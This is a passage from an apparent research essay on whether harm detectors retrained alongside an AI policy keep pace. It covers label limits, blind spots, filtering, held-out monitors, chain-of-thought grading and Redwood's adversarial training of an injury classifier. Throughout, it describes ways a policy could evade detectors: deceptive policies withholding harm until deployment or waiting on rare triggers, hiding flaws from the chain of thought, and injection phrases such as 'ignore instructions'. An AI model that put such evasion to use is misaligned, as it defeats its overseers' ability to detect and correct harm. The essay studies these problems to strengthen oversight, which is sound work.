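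Regret bounds compare a harm detector's decisions to pass or flag outputs with those of the best detector that training could have found. These guarantees don't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, so they are relevant to a policy that keeps changing. If one of the detectors that training could have found would correctly judge everything the policy produces during training, a detector that meets the bound approaches that accuracy on average.

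The proof of the guarantee covers only convex losses, where the error surface is bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads toward the best solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano argues informally that they should behave similarly. He says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

The bound is also of little use if ρ · k is large compared with everything at stake. During training, the detector can miss a dangerous plan without causing a disaster if nobody carries out the engineering assistant's plans and the assistant can't act on its own. In deployment, a single missed plan could be catastrophic. If we ignore constants and set ρ and k to 1, the bound allows 1,000 misses in a million decisions and 10,000 in a hundred million. The allowed miss rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but the allowed number of misses keeps growing. A detector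 can therefore keep pace on average and still not be reliable enough to prevent catastrophic harm.

### Testing the premises

The equal-knowledge and concentration arguments both assume that the oracle labels outputs correctly. Ziegler and colleagues make the same assumption for their setting. The two arguments' other premises can be disputed even if the oracle is perfect.

**The detector may be smaller than the policy.** A detector must score every training output, so developers have a reason to keep it small. Redwood's own project did not meet the equal-knowledge premise, because its detector had 304 million parameters, its story generator had 2.7 billion, and the two came from different pretrained models. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of the detector's failures came from its limited ability and that a larger model would do much better. But they expected larger models to leave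 them in "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

One way to help the detector keep pace is to have it share weights with the policy. The developer can add a small output layer that reads the policy's internal features and returns a harm score. This gives the detector access to much of the information encoded in the policy's network and adds little computation. But further policy training changes those features, so the developer has to keep refitting the output layer or attach it to a saved copy of the policy.

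**The policy may learn things that the detector doesn't.** An engineering assistant that tests thousands of designs in simulation might learn that a certain joint fails under vibration. A detector that started from the original pretrained model wouldn't have this information, and might pass a plan that relies on the joint. The policy's reward also includes the detector's score for every output it tries, so the policy can find harmful outputs that the detector misses by trial and error, without having learned that they are harmful. Ziegler's narrower claim assumes little new data, but a long training run adds a great deal.

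The developer can initialize each new detector from the current policy's weights and then train it on all the examples labeled so far. The detector then starts each round with the policy's latest knowledge, though it still falls behind during the round. It also still needs labels, because knowing that a joint fails doesn't determine whether that failure counts as catastrophic.

**The policy may cause harm too rarely to supply examples.** Ziegler describes a policy that behaves well in training but fails at random, rarely enough to go unnoticed there but often enough to matter in deployment. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people checking a few tens of thousands of outputs in training and the policy producing hundreds of millions in deployment. Suppose that people label 50,000 outputs, the policy later produces 500 million, and one in 5 million is catastrophic. The labeled outputs have a 99%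 chance of including no catastrophe, but the developer should expect about 100 in deployment.

Part of the reply is that ordinary reward pressure doesn't favor this pattern. If harmful outputs earn more reward than ordinary work, training should make them more common, as in the table above. But this concentration argument doesn't help if harm stays rare because its trigger is rare, because it earns no more reward than ordinary work, or because the policy is deliberately avoiding detection.

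The developer could instead train a separate attacker to get harmful outputs past the detector. Because the attacker is rewarded for every success, training pushes it to cause harm often, and its outputs provide the concentrated examples that the policy does not. This restores the active search that Amodei and colleagues proposed. Redwood tried and failed to fine-tune a language model as an attacker. Bukharin and colleagues trained one that worked against reward models until two rounds of retraining made the reward models resistant. But an attacker can't help if the policy's harm depends on a trigger that the attacker never finds.

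### What the view predicts

If the detector can keep pace, less and less harm should get past it over repeated rounds. The best measure is the share of all the current policy's outputs that the oracle labels harmful but the detector passes. The false negative rate and results on a fixed test set can both mislead, for the reasons given earlier. The experiment also needs a matching run with a frozen detector.

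| Measurement | Prediction if the detector keeps pace | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | Rise between updates, but peak lower each round | Peaks stay level or grow |
| Labels needed to repair a new blind spot | Stay level or fall | Rise each round |
| Effort needed to find the next blind spot | Grows each round | Stays level or falls |
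| Blind spots repaired in earlier rounds | Mostly stay closed | Often reopen |
| Detector built from the current policy | Beats a smaller or older one given the same labels | Does no better |

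## The case that the detector falls behind

Several arguments that the detector falls behind depend on the oracle's labels being wrong or the policy's harmful outputs not appearing during training. In others, the labels are correct and the harmful outputs do appear, but the labels arrive too slowly or the detector learns the wrong thing from them.

### When the detector is weaker than the policy

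ARC describes two ways its default detector, a weaker but trusted AI system, could fail. The policy might suggest a catastrophic action that the weaker system doesn't recognize as catastrophic. Or the weaker system might flag harmless actions that even a benign policy sometimes suggests, much as image classifiers can misjudge pictures that look ordinary to people.

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer wants to learn. ARC mainly worries about a deceptive policy, which is harmful but pretends to be benign during training. Such a policy would probably propose a catastrophic action occasionally, when it mistook a training situation for a real opportunity. A benign policy would almost never propose one by accident, because catastrophic actions are complex. The developer could therefore tell the two apart by how often the detector flags them.

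Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deceptive policy slips once in a billion outputs and the benign policy never does:

| Share of catastrophes flagged | Share of harmless actions flagged | Flag rate, deceptive policy | Flag rate, benign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁷ | 1.009 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

All these rates are too low to measure by sampling, so the developer would need a tail-risk estimate. With a good estimate, the developer can tell the policies apart even if the detector catches only one catastrophe in a thousand, but not if it has no chance of recognizing the catastrophe. In the last row, the detector catches nearly every catastrophe, but false alarms are so much more common than slips that the two flag rates differ by less than 1%.

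Retraining alone doesn't fix missed catastrophes or false alarms. To learn to catch a catastrophe it missed, the detector needs an example that the oracle has labeled harmful. If the best oracle available is the weaker system's slow, careful check, it will miss the same catastrophes. False alarms are easier to correct once someone finds them, because the oracle can label the action harmless. But if the detector flags one harmless action in ten million, a sample of 10,000 actions has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a false alarm. A deliberate search could find more, but each correction also trains the detector to pass similar actions, some of which might be harmful.

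ARC replies that "no chance" is a demanding condition. Its example is an AI system guarding a diamond against thieves who tamper with the sensors. Even a skilled thief might get caught one time in a trillion, and training could use that tiny probability without any examples of sophisticated tampering. ARC also thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail than the definition of catastrophe. It has therefore not made better detectors a priority, though it hopes to strengthen imperfect ones with mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to detect when an action looks benign only because the policy chose it to look that way.

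### The label limit

An oracle's systematic mistakes can make co-training fail even if the policy isn't deceptive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of a policy's 1,000 outputs are harmful. The oracle checks all 1,000 and recognizes 40 of the harmful ones, but it marks the other 10 as safe because they cause a kind of harm it can't detect, such as a design failure that appears only after years of use.

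Suppose also that retraining works perfectly, so the detector reproduces the oracle's labels. It now flags outputs like the 40 and passes outputs like the 10. Ordinary outputs earn 1.0, harmful outputs earn 1.5, and a flag subtracts 10, as in the earlier example. The same formula for limited optimization then gives the next round's results:

| Stage | Harmful outputs per 1,000 | Harmful outputs the oracle finds |
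|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 40 |
| Second round, β = 0.25 | 72 | 0 |
| Second round, β = 0.1 | 610 | 0 |

The policy has become more harmful, but the developer sees measured harm fall from 4% to zero. The detector agrees with every label, so its measured false negative and false positive rates are both zero. A new detector trained on the same labels wouldn't reveal the increase in harm.

Retraining can also remove protection the developer already had. If the original detector flagged 6 of the 10 harmful outputs that the oracle marked as safe, those flags would count as false alarms, and retraining would teach the detector to stop raising them. A frozen detector would have done better on this kind of harm.

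Collecting more labels doesn't fix the oracle's consistent mistakes, which the policy can exploit. Labeling ten times as many outputs would bring 100 mistaken labels instead of 10. More labels would help if the oracle made its mistakes at random. Suppose it had a 20% chance of missing any harmful output, whatever the kind. A majority vote of three independent checks would cut the miss rate to about 10%. A detector trained on many single labels could do even better, by learning that outputs of a certain kind are labeled harmful about 80% of the time and flagging them all.

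Cautious labeling partly addresses this problem. Ziegler and colleagues let their labelers answer "Unsure" and treated those examples as injurious during training. If labelers had been unsure about 6 of the 10 missed outputs, the detector would have learned to flag those 6, though the policy could still shift toward producing outputs like the other 4. Ziegler told AXRP that he would now define catastrophe narrowly and train the detector on a wider category around it, to leave a safety margin. This works if the harm the oracle can't recognize resembles the harm it can. Both measures also make the detector flag more harmless outputs.

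A defender of co-training can also say that the label limit isn't specific to co-training, since any other method trained on the same labels would inherit the same errors. In the same interview, Ziegler follows Christiano in dividing AI safety into two problems: getting a good training signal and making the system reliable given that signal. Redwood's project took correct labels for granted so that it could study reliability alone. The defense is fair, but it means that success with a near-perfect oracle, such as a game that registers every lost life, is weak evidence about harms that people or trusted models consistently overlook.

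### No free lunch when searching for errors

Even with a perfect oracle, the developer has to find the detector's errors before anyone can label them. Redwood's researchers made an informal argument, which they called a "no free lunch" theorem, that any method for picking out outputs the detector has probably misjudged could also run as part of the detector. A search that takes little compute therefore finds only errors that some available model could already have caught.

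Suppose the detector has passed a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A second model marks 1,000 of the million as suspicious, including 60 of the harmful ones. Labeling the suspicious outputs finds 60 errors, whereas labeling 1,000 random ones would find 0.1 on average. But the developer could have caught the same 60 without any labels, by flagging every output that either model marks as suspicious. The other 40 harmful outputs would get past both models, and searching this way doesn't help find them.

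The second model doesn't have to be another harm detector. If the detector rejects 99 attempts at the same task and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance is more likely than usual to be a mistake. A developer could send such outputs to the oracle or make the detector stricter after each rejection.

Redwood's researchers added that these searches can still save resources, because the developer can use the extra models to choose examples for labeling and then train a single detector to replace them all. Ziegler told AXRP that Redwood had tried labeling the examples on which a group of classifiers disagreed. This made better use of the labels, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

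The labels do help in the illustration, because they separate the 60 harmful outputs from the 940 harmless ones that the second model also flagged. The combined detector would have flagged all 1,000. The detector may also generalize from the 60 to some of the remaining 40.

The argument covers choosing among existing outputs, but an attacker can instead construct new ones by starting with an output known to be harmful and rewording it until the detector passes it. The attacker knows the original output's label, while the detector has no label for the new output it judges. But the attacker still has to check that the reworded version is harmful. Ziegler gave the need for this check as one of the main reasons Redwood relied on people. If another model could reliably tell whether an altered passage still contained an injury, Redwood should have used that model as its classifier.

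People and other trusted oracles can therefore supply knowledge that no available model has, which is why Filan's objection about new labels matters. The dispute is then about whether the oracle can label enough outputs. If the policy produces ten million outputs in a round and the oracle labels 10,000, the policy receives 1,000 detector scores for every label the detector learns from. To keep up, the detector has to generalize far beyond the labeled outputs.

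### Learning the attack instead of the harm

A correct label indicates whether an output is harmful, but not which feature makes it harmful. If all the examples from one attack method share an incidental feature, the detector can reduce its training error by learning that feature. It will then look robust in tests that use the same method, but it will miss harmful outputs that lack the feature.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how this happens when developers train language-model agents to resist malicious instructions. In the training data, attacks often contain phrases such as "ignore instructions", while harmless examples rarely do. Many attacks also appear near the end of the input, where the agent reads results from its tools. Either the phrase or the position predicts an attack well in that data, so training rewards the model for reacting to them. The resulting model misses attacks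 that avoid the usual phrases and refuses harmless requests that contain them.

Co-training could produce the same problem, because the policy's outputs in any one round tend to resemble each other. Suppose the engineering assistant hides dangerous steps in long appendices. After retraining, the detector might flag any plan with a long appendix, including harmless ones. The assistant could then move the dangerous steps into the main text.

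Redwood's researchers came to suspect that this explained much of the apparent improvement in their injury detector. They had collected attacks in a few large batches, and Ziegler told AXRP that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies. However, detectors that Ziegler and colleagues trained on earlier kinds of attack also became harder to fool with their later rewriting tool, which is some evidence against a pure signature effect. All the examples originally came from human contractors, though, so habits common to all the attacks could explain part of that result.

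The researchers proposed fixing this by retraining the detector much more often, in small batches. Once the detector can recognize attacks by a telltale feature, attacks with that feature stop getting past it. Attackers then have to try something else, and eventually have to write examples that look like ordinary text. This favors co-training, which can update the detector many times. But co-training works this way only if the attacks stay strong enough to fool the detector. If they stop succeeding because the attacker has run out of ideas, the detector may have learned only to resist that attacker.

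The developer can also change the training data so that the mark no longer predicts the label. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a prompt classifier by disguising both harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, the system tries a limited number of disguises, stops when the classifier mislabels one, and trains the classifier on that version. Because harmless prompts get disguised too, an elaborate format is no longer a sign of harm. The disguise has to preserve the prompt's intent, or the original label will be wrong.

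*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains detectors without attack examples, using plainly worded harmful requests instead, and tests them on six attack methods. Across three models that process images and text, the average AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.985 with either of two training collections of harmful requests. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that a detector can learn more than the features of particular attacks. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate at a threshold that users will tolerate, and the test attacks were fixed, whereas a policy in co-training adapts to the detector's scores.

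*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a classifier against an attacker that adapts. A language model rewrote 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, using the classifier's score as feedback, and evaded the classifier only 3.3% of the time. Attacks based on standard templates succeeded 1% of the time, but the classifier had seen similar patterns in training. The most effective attacks were strings of text optimized directly against a model. The rewriting result counts against the view that any adaptive attacker will quickly evade a classifier. Still, 20 attempts per prompt put far less pressure on a classifier than a long training run, in which every success also changes the policy.

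### Harm withheld during training

A deceptive policy could defeat co-training by behaving well throughout training. The oracle's labels can then all be correct, and the detector can match every one of them. But the concentration argument doesn't apply to such a policy, and the detector gets no training data on the harmful outputs the policy would produce afterward.

One version of this problem is random failures too rare to appear in the labeled sample. Another, which Ziegler described on AXRP, is a policy that waits for a striking change showing that training is over. Developers can try to fake such a change and watch what the policy does. But ARC points out that the policy might wait for an input the developers don't know about or can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve.

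AXRP quotes an extreme example from Redwood's paper, in which a policy misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so only about one input in 10²⁴ would trigger the behavior. Someone who examined the policy's weights might discover the rule and still be unable to construct an input that triggers it, so they would have no harmful output to label.

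Filan suggested that a policy might steer events toward a situation unlike anything in its training and misbehave only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable, and that the oversight process should catch it. Treating the steering as a failure gives the detector a chance to learn before the policy reaches that situation, but only if the oracle can recognize steering when each step looks harmless.

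Another reply is to estimate tail risk, which doesn't require an example of the harm. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* notes that finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the hash function's output as random. For a deceptive policy, the paper suggests a distribution of inputs wide enough to give nonzero probability to anything the policy might meet in deployment. The developer would then estimate how often the policy causes a catastrophe on that distribution. Because the distribution includes many strange inputs, catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a benign policy could never cause one by accident.

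ARC suggests building wide distributions by adding noise to the training inputs or by using the process testers use to generate attacks, but acknowledges that realistic triggers might make up a tiny share of either distribution. If the policy predicts a specific opportunity that the developers don't know about, the estimate could still miss it. ARC hopes eventually to include in the estimate all the information the policy has about its future inputs. Even then, the estimate would count only the harm the detector flags. Co-training provides no examples of withheld harm, so the detector would have to recognize it by generalizing from the harm the policy did show.

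## The case for keeping detector and policy training apart

Many of the problems with co-training arise because the policy learns from the detector's scores. A developer can avoid this by training the detector separately and using it to filter outputs, or can keep at least one detector out of the reward as a check. ARC's approach trains the policy against a detector, but it might work even with a detector that misses nearly everything.

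### Filtering outputs

A filter checks each output before anyone uses it. If the detector flags one, the system discards it and the policy tries again. Redwood's researchers used their injury detector this way. About 2.5% of the story continuations in their original dataset contained an injury. They estimated that the filter, before any adversarial training, cut this to 0.003% on ordinary prompts.

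As a second step, Redwood had planned to distill the filtered system into a single story generator that would be reliable without a filter. The researchers started looking into reinforcement learning for this, but found that they would have to invent special algorithms to reach very high reliability. They also realized that the main benefit would be needing less compute to run the system. If a filter accepts a fraction *a* of the policy's outputs, the system needs 1/*a* attempts on average to produce an accepted one. Redwood's cautious threshold rejected over half of the sentences, so each accepted sentence took more than two attempts on average.

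The researchers concluded that a developer could save most of the same computation more easily without distillation. Ordinary reinforcement learning could make the policy 99.9% reliable, so the filter would need an average of only 1/0.999, or about 1.001, attempts per output. If the detector were an extra output head on the policy's network, filtering would add only about 0.1% to the computation, so Redwood dropped the distillation step. It never built the combined model, which might perform somewhat worse than two separate ones. The researchers' later note that they no longer completely stood by their claims also applies to this argument.

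Filtering does not necessarily make the released outputs safer than training with a penalty does. In the example with 100 kinds of harm, suppose that the developer trains the policy only for usefulness, with β = 0.1. Harmful outputs earn more than ordinary ones, so they grow to about 60% of what the policy produces. The filter then removes the 99 kinds that the detector recognizes:

| Method | Harmful share of released outputs | Flagged share of the policy's outputs | Attempts per released output |
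|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | 1.5% | About 0 | 1 |
| Filter after training | 1.5% | 59% | 2.5 |

The harmful share is the same under both methods because the usefulness reward favors the kind of harmful output that the detector misses. But with the filter, the developer can easily see that the policy is dangerous because it triggers the detector on 59% of its outputs, while the penalized policy triggers almost no flags. The developer can also fix the filter to catch what it missed without retraining the policy.

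Redwood's cheaper plan loses part of this advantage if the ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same detector as the filter. Training could then teach the policy to get past the detector, in which case running the detector again as a filter would catch nothing new.

### When filtering costs too much or has no fallback

Redwood's 0.1% figure depends on a detector that needs little enough computing power to run as an output head. ARC envisions a slow detector that queries the policy and runs experiments. If one check took 100 times as much computing power as producing the output, checking every output would increase the total computing power needed about a hundredfold.

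AI companies' current monitoring falls between these extremes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators. With a 20% budget, a check that costs 100 times as much as generating an output could cover only one output in 500, and it would never examine harmful outputs that the classifiers missed.

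OpenAI's system also has an easier task than a filter, because it raises alerts and doesn't have to approve each output in advance. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Alerting and then pausing is useful only if the harm takes longer to happen than this process does and pausing is safe.

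ARC also objects to filtering because pausing isn't always safe. An engineering assistant can usually withhold a plan without causing harm. But if a system is controlling the pressure in a chemical plant during an emergency, blocking its action could cause an explosion. The policy could try again, but this helps only if it finds an action the filter accepts in time. In such settings, a filter can't substitute for training the policy to be reliable before deployment.

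### Keeping a detector out of the reward

Developers also use detectors to judge whether a policy is safe to deploy. A detector whose scores were part of the reward provides weak evidence of safety, because a low flag rate could mean that the policy has stopped causing harm or that it has learned to evade the detector. A held-out detector can help distinguish these cases, since the policy never trained against its scores.

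How much a held-out detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the detector used in training. Suppose that each misses 100 of the same 1,000 harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, about 10 outputs get past both. The harmful outputs that the policy still produces after training will tend to be the kinds the first detector misses, and the held-out detector would catch about 90% of those. But detectors trained on the same labels may miss mostly the same outputs. If 80 of the first detector's 100 misses also get past the held-out detector, it catches only 20% of them.

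A held-out detector also becomes less informative if the developer keeps acting on its results. Suppose a harmful policy has a 10% chance of passing the held-out check, and the developer discards each policy that fails and trains another. If all the policies are harmful and their results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten passes.

In co-training, outputs that only the held-out detector flags are excellent candidates for the oracle to label, because they may reveal the training detector's blind spots. But if the developer retrains the training detector on those labels, it starts to penalize the policy for what the held-out detector recognizes, and the developer would eventually need a new held-out detector.

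AI companies have applied a similar argument to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a detector used in training could read the chain of thought, it might find a flaw that the policy had hidden in a design. But the policy would then earn more reward by leaving the flaw out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that rewarding reasoning for appearing aligned could lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts while it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore has a rule against directly grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

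In September 2026, OpenAI made this part of a broader proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders and tuning the graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments.

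OpenAI thus supports keeping one signal, not all harm detection, out of the reward. Its August post on pacing development describes improving reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior. OpenAI doesn't say there whether alerts from its monitoring system also affect the reward.

Keeping a signal out of the reward has proved difficult. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

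Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models before Anthropic noticed it. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of chains of thought in one of those models.

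These cases suggest that limited exposure does not always visibly ruin a held-out signal. They also show that a developer has to verify that the signal was kept separate, since a rule against grading it did not prevent grading. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. Such tests might also detect indirect effects. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so penalizing harmful answers could change both.

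### A one-in-a-million detector

In the discussion of ARC's post on tail risk, a defender of the approach argued that a detector could be good enough for training if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe and the developer had a good way to estimate tail risk. A detector that caught only one catastrophe in a million would be nearly useless as a filter.

Leaving false positives aside, the probability of a flag is again p = h × d, the probability of harm times the share of harm that the detector flags. If d can never fall below 10⁻⁶, then

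h ≤ 10⁶ × p.

To keep the probability of harm below one in a billion, the developer would train the policy until p was below 10⁻¹⁵. The policy could lower p by making its harm harder to detect, but only by a factor of at most one million, even if the detector caught every catastrophe at first. Any further reduction would have to come from causing less harm.

A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to check by sampling, so we would have to rely on the estimate. In ARC's earlier example, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ assumed that the detector's three conditions were independent. If the same dangerous plan produced all three, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶.

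ARC acknowledges that one of its main approaches, which models a network's activity one layer at a time, can miss such connections. It gives the example of a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. The results always match, but the method can treat them as separate coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

False alarms must also be extremely rare, since even one per billion harmless outputs would swamp a target of 10⁻¹⁵.

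A skeptic in the same discussion objected that the kind of detector ARC has in mind, a weaker AI system that examines a plan carefully, would write a long chain of thought in which every token affects the rest. Estimating how often this process ends in a flag could be much harder than for a network that runs once. The defender replied that the difference is probably not that large, because even the single-run case seems to require an estimator that can follow the abstract concepts a network uses, and longer reasoning would call for similar methods.

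The argument fails completely for any kind of catastrophe that the detector cannot catch. For that kind, d is zero, so it adds nothing to p, however often it happens. Training to lower p then does not penalize the policy for causing it, even if the detector catches every other kind.

It may also be hard to guarantee even a one-in-a-million chance of detecting a harmful plan. A detector that always gives the same plan the same score will either always catch it or always miss it, so any chance in between has to come from variation in how the policy words the plan, in the circumstances, or in random choices the detector makes. Some of this variation disappears if the policy learns to use wording that the detector misses.

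### Why an action looks harmless

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC hopes will strengthen imperfect detectors, examines how the policy produced an action. A harmless action and a harmful one chosen to look harmless might appear the same to the detector, but the policy would have produced them differently. For instance, it might have to predict what the detector would flag in order to disguise a dangerous plan. ARC thinks it should be possible to distinguish the two cases.

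In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied models that respond to factors their supervisors don't know about. They trained detectors on the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked well across all models and tasks. They concluded that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

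*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing each new output with a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight given to one training example would affect the model's behavior on another. If two cases depend on the model's parameters in similar ways, they probably use the same internal mechanisms, so an output with little connection to the trusted examples is suspicious. The person checking the model needs access to its parameters but doesn't need to know its training method or data.

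Flagging actions produced by an unusual mechanism could give the developer a chance of catching harm that an ordinary detector would always miss. However, an unusual mechanism isn't necessarily harmful, since a policy may also need new methods to solve a new engineering problem. A harder problem arises if the policy was already choosing its actions to look harmless when the developer collected the trusted set, because that deceptive process would then count as normal.

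The developer must also decide whether to include the anomaly score in the penalty. Including it might lead the policy to produce harmful plans through mechanisms that resemble its normal ones. Leaving it out would avoid this pressure and keep the anomaly detector as an independent check, but the detector would then not raise the estimated chance of detection that the policy trains against.

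## Evidence on whether the detector keeps pace

Few researchers have repeatedly retrained a harm detector on the outputs of the policy it penalizes, and none of those discussed so far ran a matching experiment with a frozen detector. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that cover only part of this process. In some, people or trained models searched for a detector's errors while the policy stayed fixed. In others, researchers trained a policy against a learned detector or reward model, then repaired that detector or reward model.

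### Redwood's injury detector

Redwood's 2022 project used models that are tiny by current standards, but it directly measured how much harder a detector became to fool. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction read three sentences from a story and proposed the next one, and the detector filtered out proposals in which someone was injured. Ziegler and colleagues counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, including illness and death. They also counted sentences that revealed an earlier injury to be worse than it had seemed.

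The detector first learned from 166,210 labeled story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

| Round | How the attack worked | New training examples | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote excerpts while watching the detector's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, reworded the manual examples, and the researchers kept versions that the detector accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
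| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited injurious excerpts with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers trained each new detector on all the adversarial examples collected up to that point. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount. People labeled every example, including the paraphrases. Only 21% of the paraphrases contained an injury, so a developer who assumed that rewording preserves harm would have mislabeled many of them.

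The researchers then compared the original detector with the one that had trained on all three attacks. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Measurement | Original detector | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Misses among 2,447 injurious excerpts in an ordinary test set | 2 | 2 |
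| Estimated injury rate after filtering | 0.003% (0–0.007%) | 0.002% (0–0.006%) |

Retraining roughly doubled the work needed to fool the detector, whether or not the contractors had the tool. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the two intermediate versions missed 3 and 2 of the same 2,447 injurious excerpts. A real improvement could easily go undetected in this test, because halving the miss rate would be expected to reduce the misses only from two to one.

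Ziegler and colleagues also tested every version of the detector on the examples that had fooled the others. Later versions caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. Examples that fooled the final detector worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining blind spots were old ones. In the toy race between fixes and new blind spots, this corresponds to few new blind spots per round, which is encouraging for co-training.

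The successful attacks also seemed to get milder. One researcher, who didn't know which detector each example had evaded, rated ten examples per detector for the severity and clarity of the injury. The average rating was lower for the more heavily trained detectors, but one person's ratings of so few examples are weak evidence. Milder cases are also harder to label. Two labelers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test excerpts and 10.2% of the adversarial ones, so the labels were least consistent on the examples where the detector most needed correction.

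The story generator never trained against the detector, so the experiment tests whether a detector can keep up with people who look for its errors, rather than a policy in training. A contractor who needs 26 minutes per success will produce about 18 in an eight-hour day. A policy can collect thousands of scores in that time, but it searches by trial and error and can't reason about what the detector might overlook.

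The contractors could also write text that the generator would almost never produce. Redwood's researchers estimated that finding one miss by randomly sampling the original system would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Training on the contractors' examples is useful only if what the detector learns from them also applies to the generator's own mistakes, and the ordinary test set was too small to show whether it did.

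### Redwood's later verdict

Redwood's researchers later decided that their first description of these results was too positive. They had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and they fell well short. They reported two problems that the doubled attack times had partly hidden.

The final detector had barely fitted its adversarial training data. At a 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in the validation set as harmless, although labelers had marked most of them injurious. It could still catch some of them in use because its working threshold was about 0.2%. Retraining might have raised an example's score from 0.1% to 1%, which is enough to flag it, even though the detector would still rate it as almost certainly harmless. Ziegler and colleagues thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written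 attacks. They had also tried repeating the adversarial examples three to five times during training, with almost no effect, so the problem probably wasn't just that ordinary excerpts outnumbered them.

The detector also still missed obvious injuries. The paper's appendix describes a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, before the text moves on to military planning. A researcher found it with the rewriting tool in about an hour. After publication, another egregious example took about 40 minutes to find, and the detector gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

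The contractors' instructions help explain why they hadn't found such cases. Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as possible while making sure the excerpt still described an injury, so they moved toward borderline injuries. The average attack time therefore mostly measures how hard it was to find a borderline miss. There is no such average for egregious misses, only a few attempts by researchers.

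The standard for a successful attack during training was also looser than it needed to be. Contractors could submit any injurious excerpt that scored below 5%, but the final system rejected everything above about 0.2%, so some of these attacks would not have passed the finished filter.

One doubling of the time an assisted attack takes is also a modest gain from 18,910 adversarial examples. If each further doubling took as many, raising that time to about 28 hours would require six more doublings, or some 113,000 more examples. Later doublings might take more examples, as the easy blind spots disappear, or fewer, if a larger detector learned more from each one.

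Redwood's researchers recommended many small rounds partly because contractors kept reusing simple tactics that worked. They had updated the detector only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Suppose contractors write 5,000 attacks, the developer updates the detector once, halfway through, and half of the attacks before the update use the same trick. The developer then pays for 1,250 examples of the trick before the detector can learn from any of them. With batches of 100, the detector could learn from the first 50 examples. Even if it needed five batches to learn to catch the trick, only about 250 examples would use it, and contractors would have to look for another one much sooner.

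Redwood did not test this recommendation. The researchers said their choices during training could explain the weak results, so the project hadn't shown that adversarial training fails. They took the results as evidence that developers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily while making many mistakes.

### Training a model to find the errors

A trained attacker resembles a policy more closely than a contractor does, because it learns from the detector's scores. Ziegler and colleagues briefly tried to build one. They trained two injury classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing excerpts that the two scored very differently.

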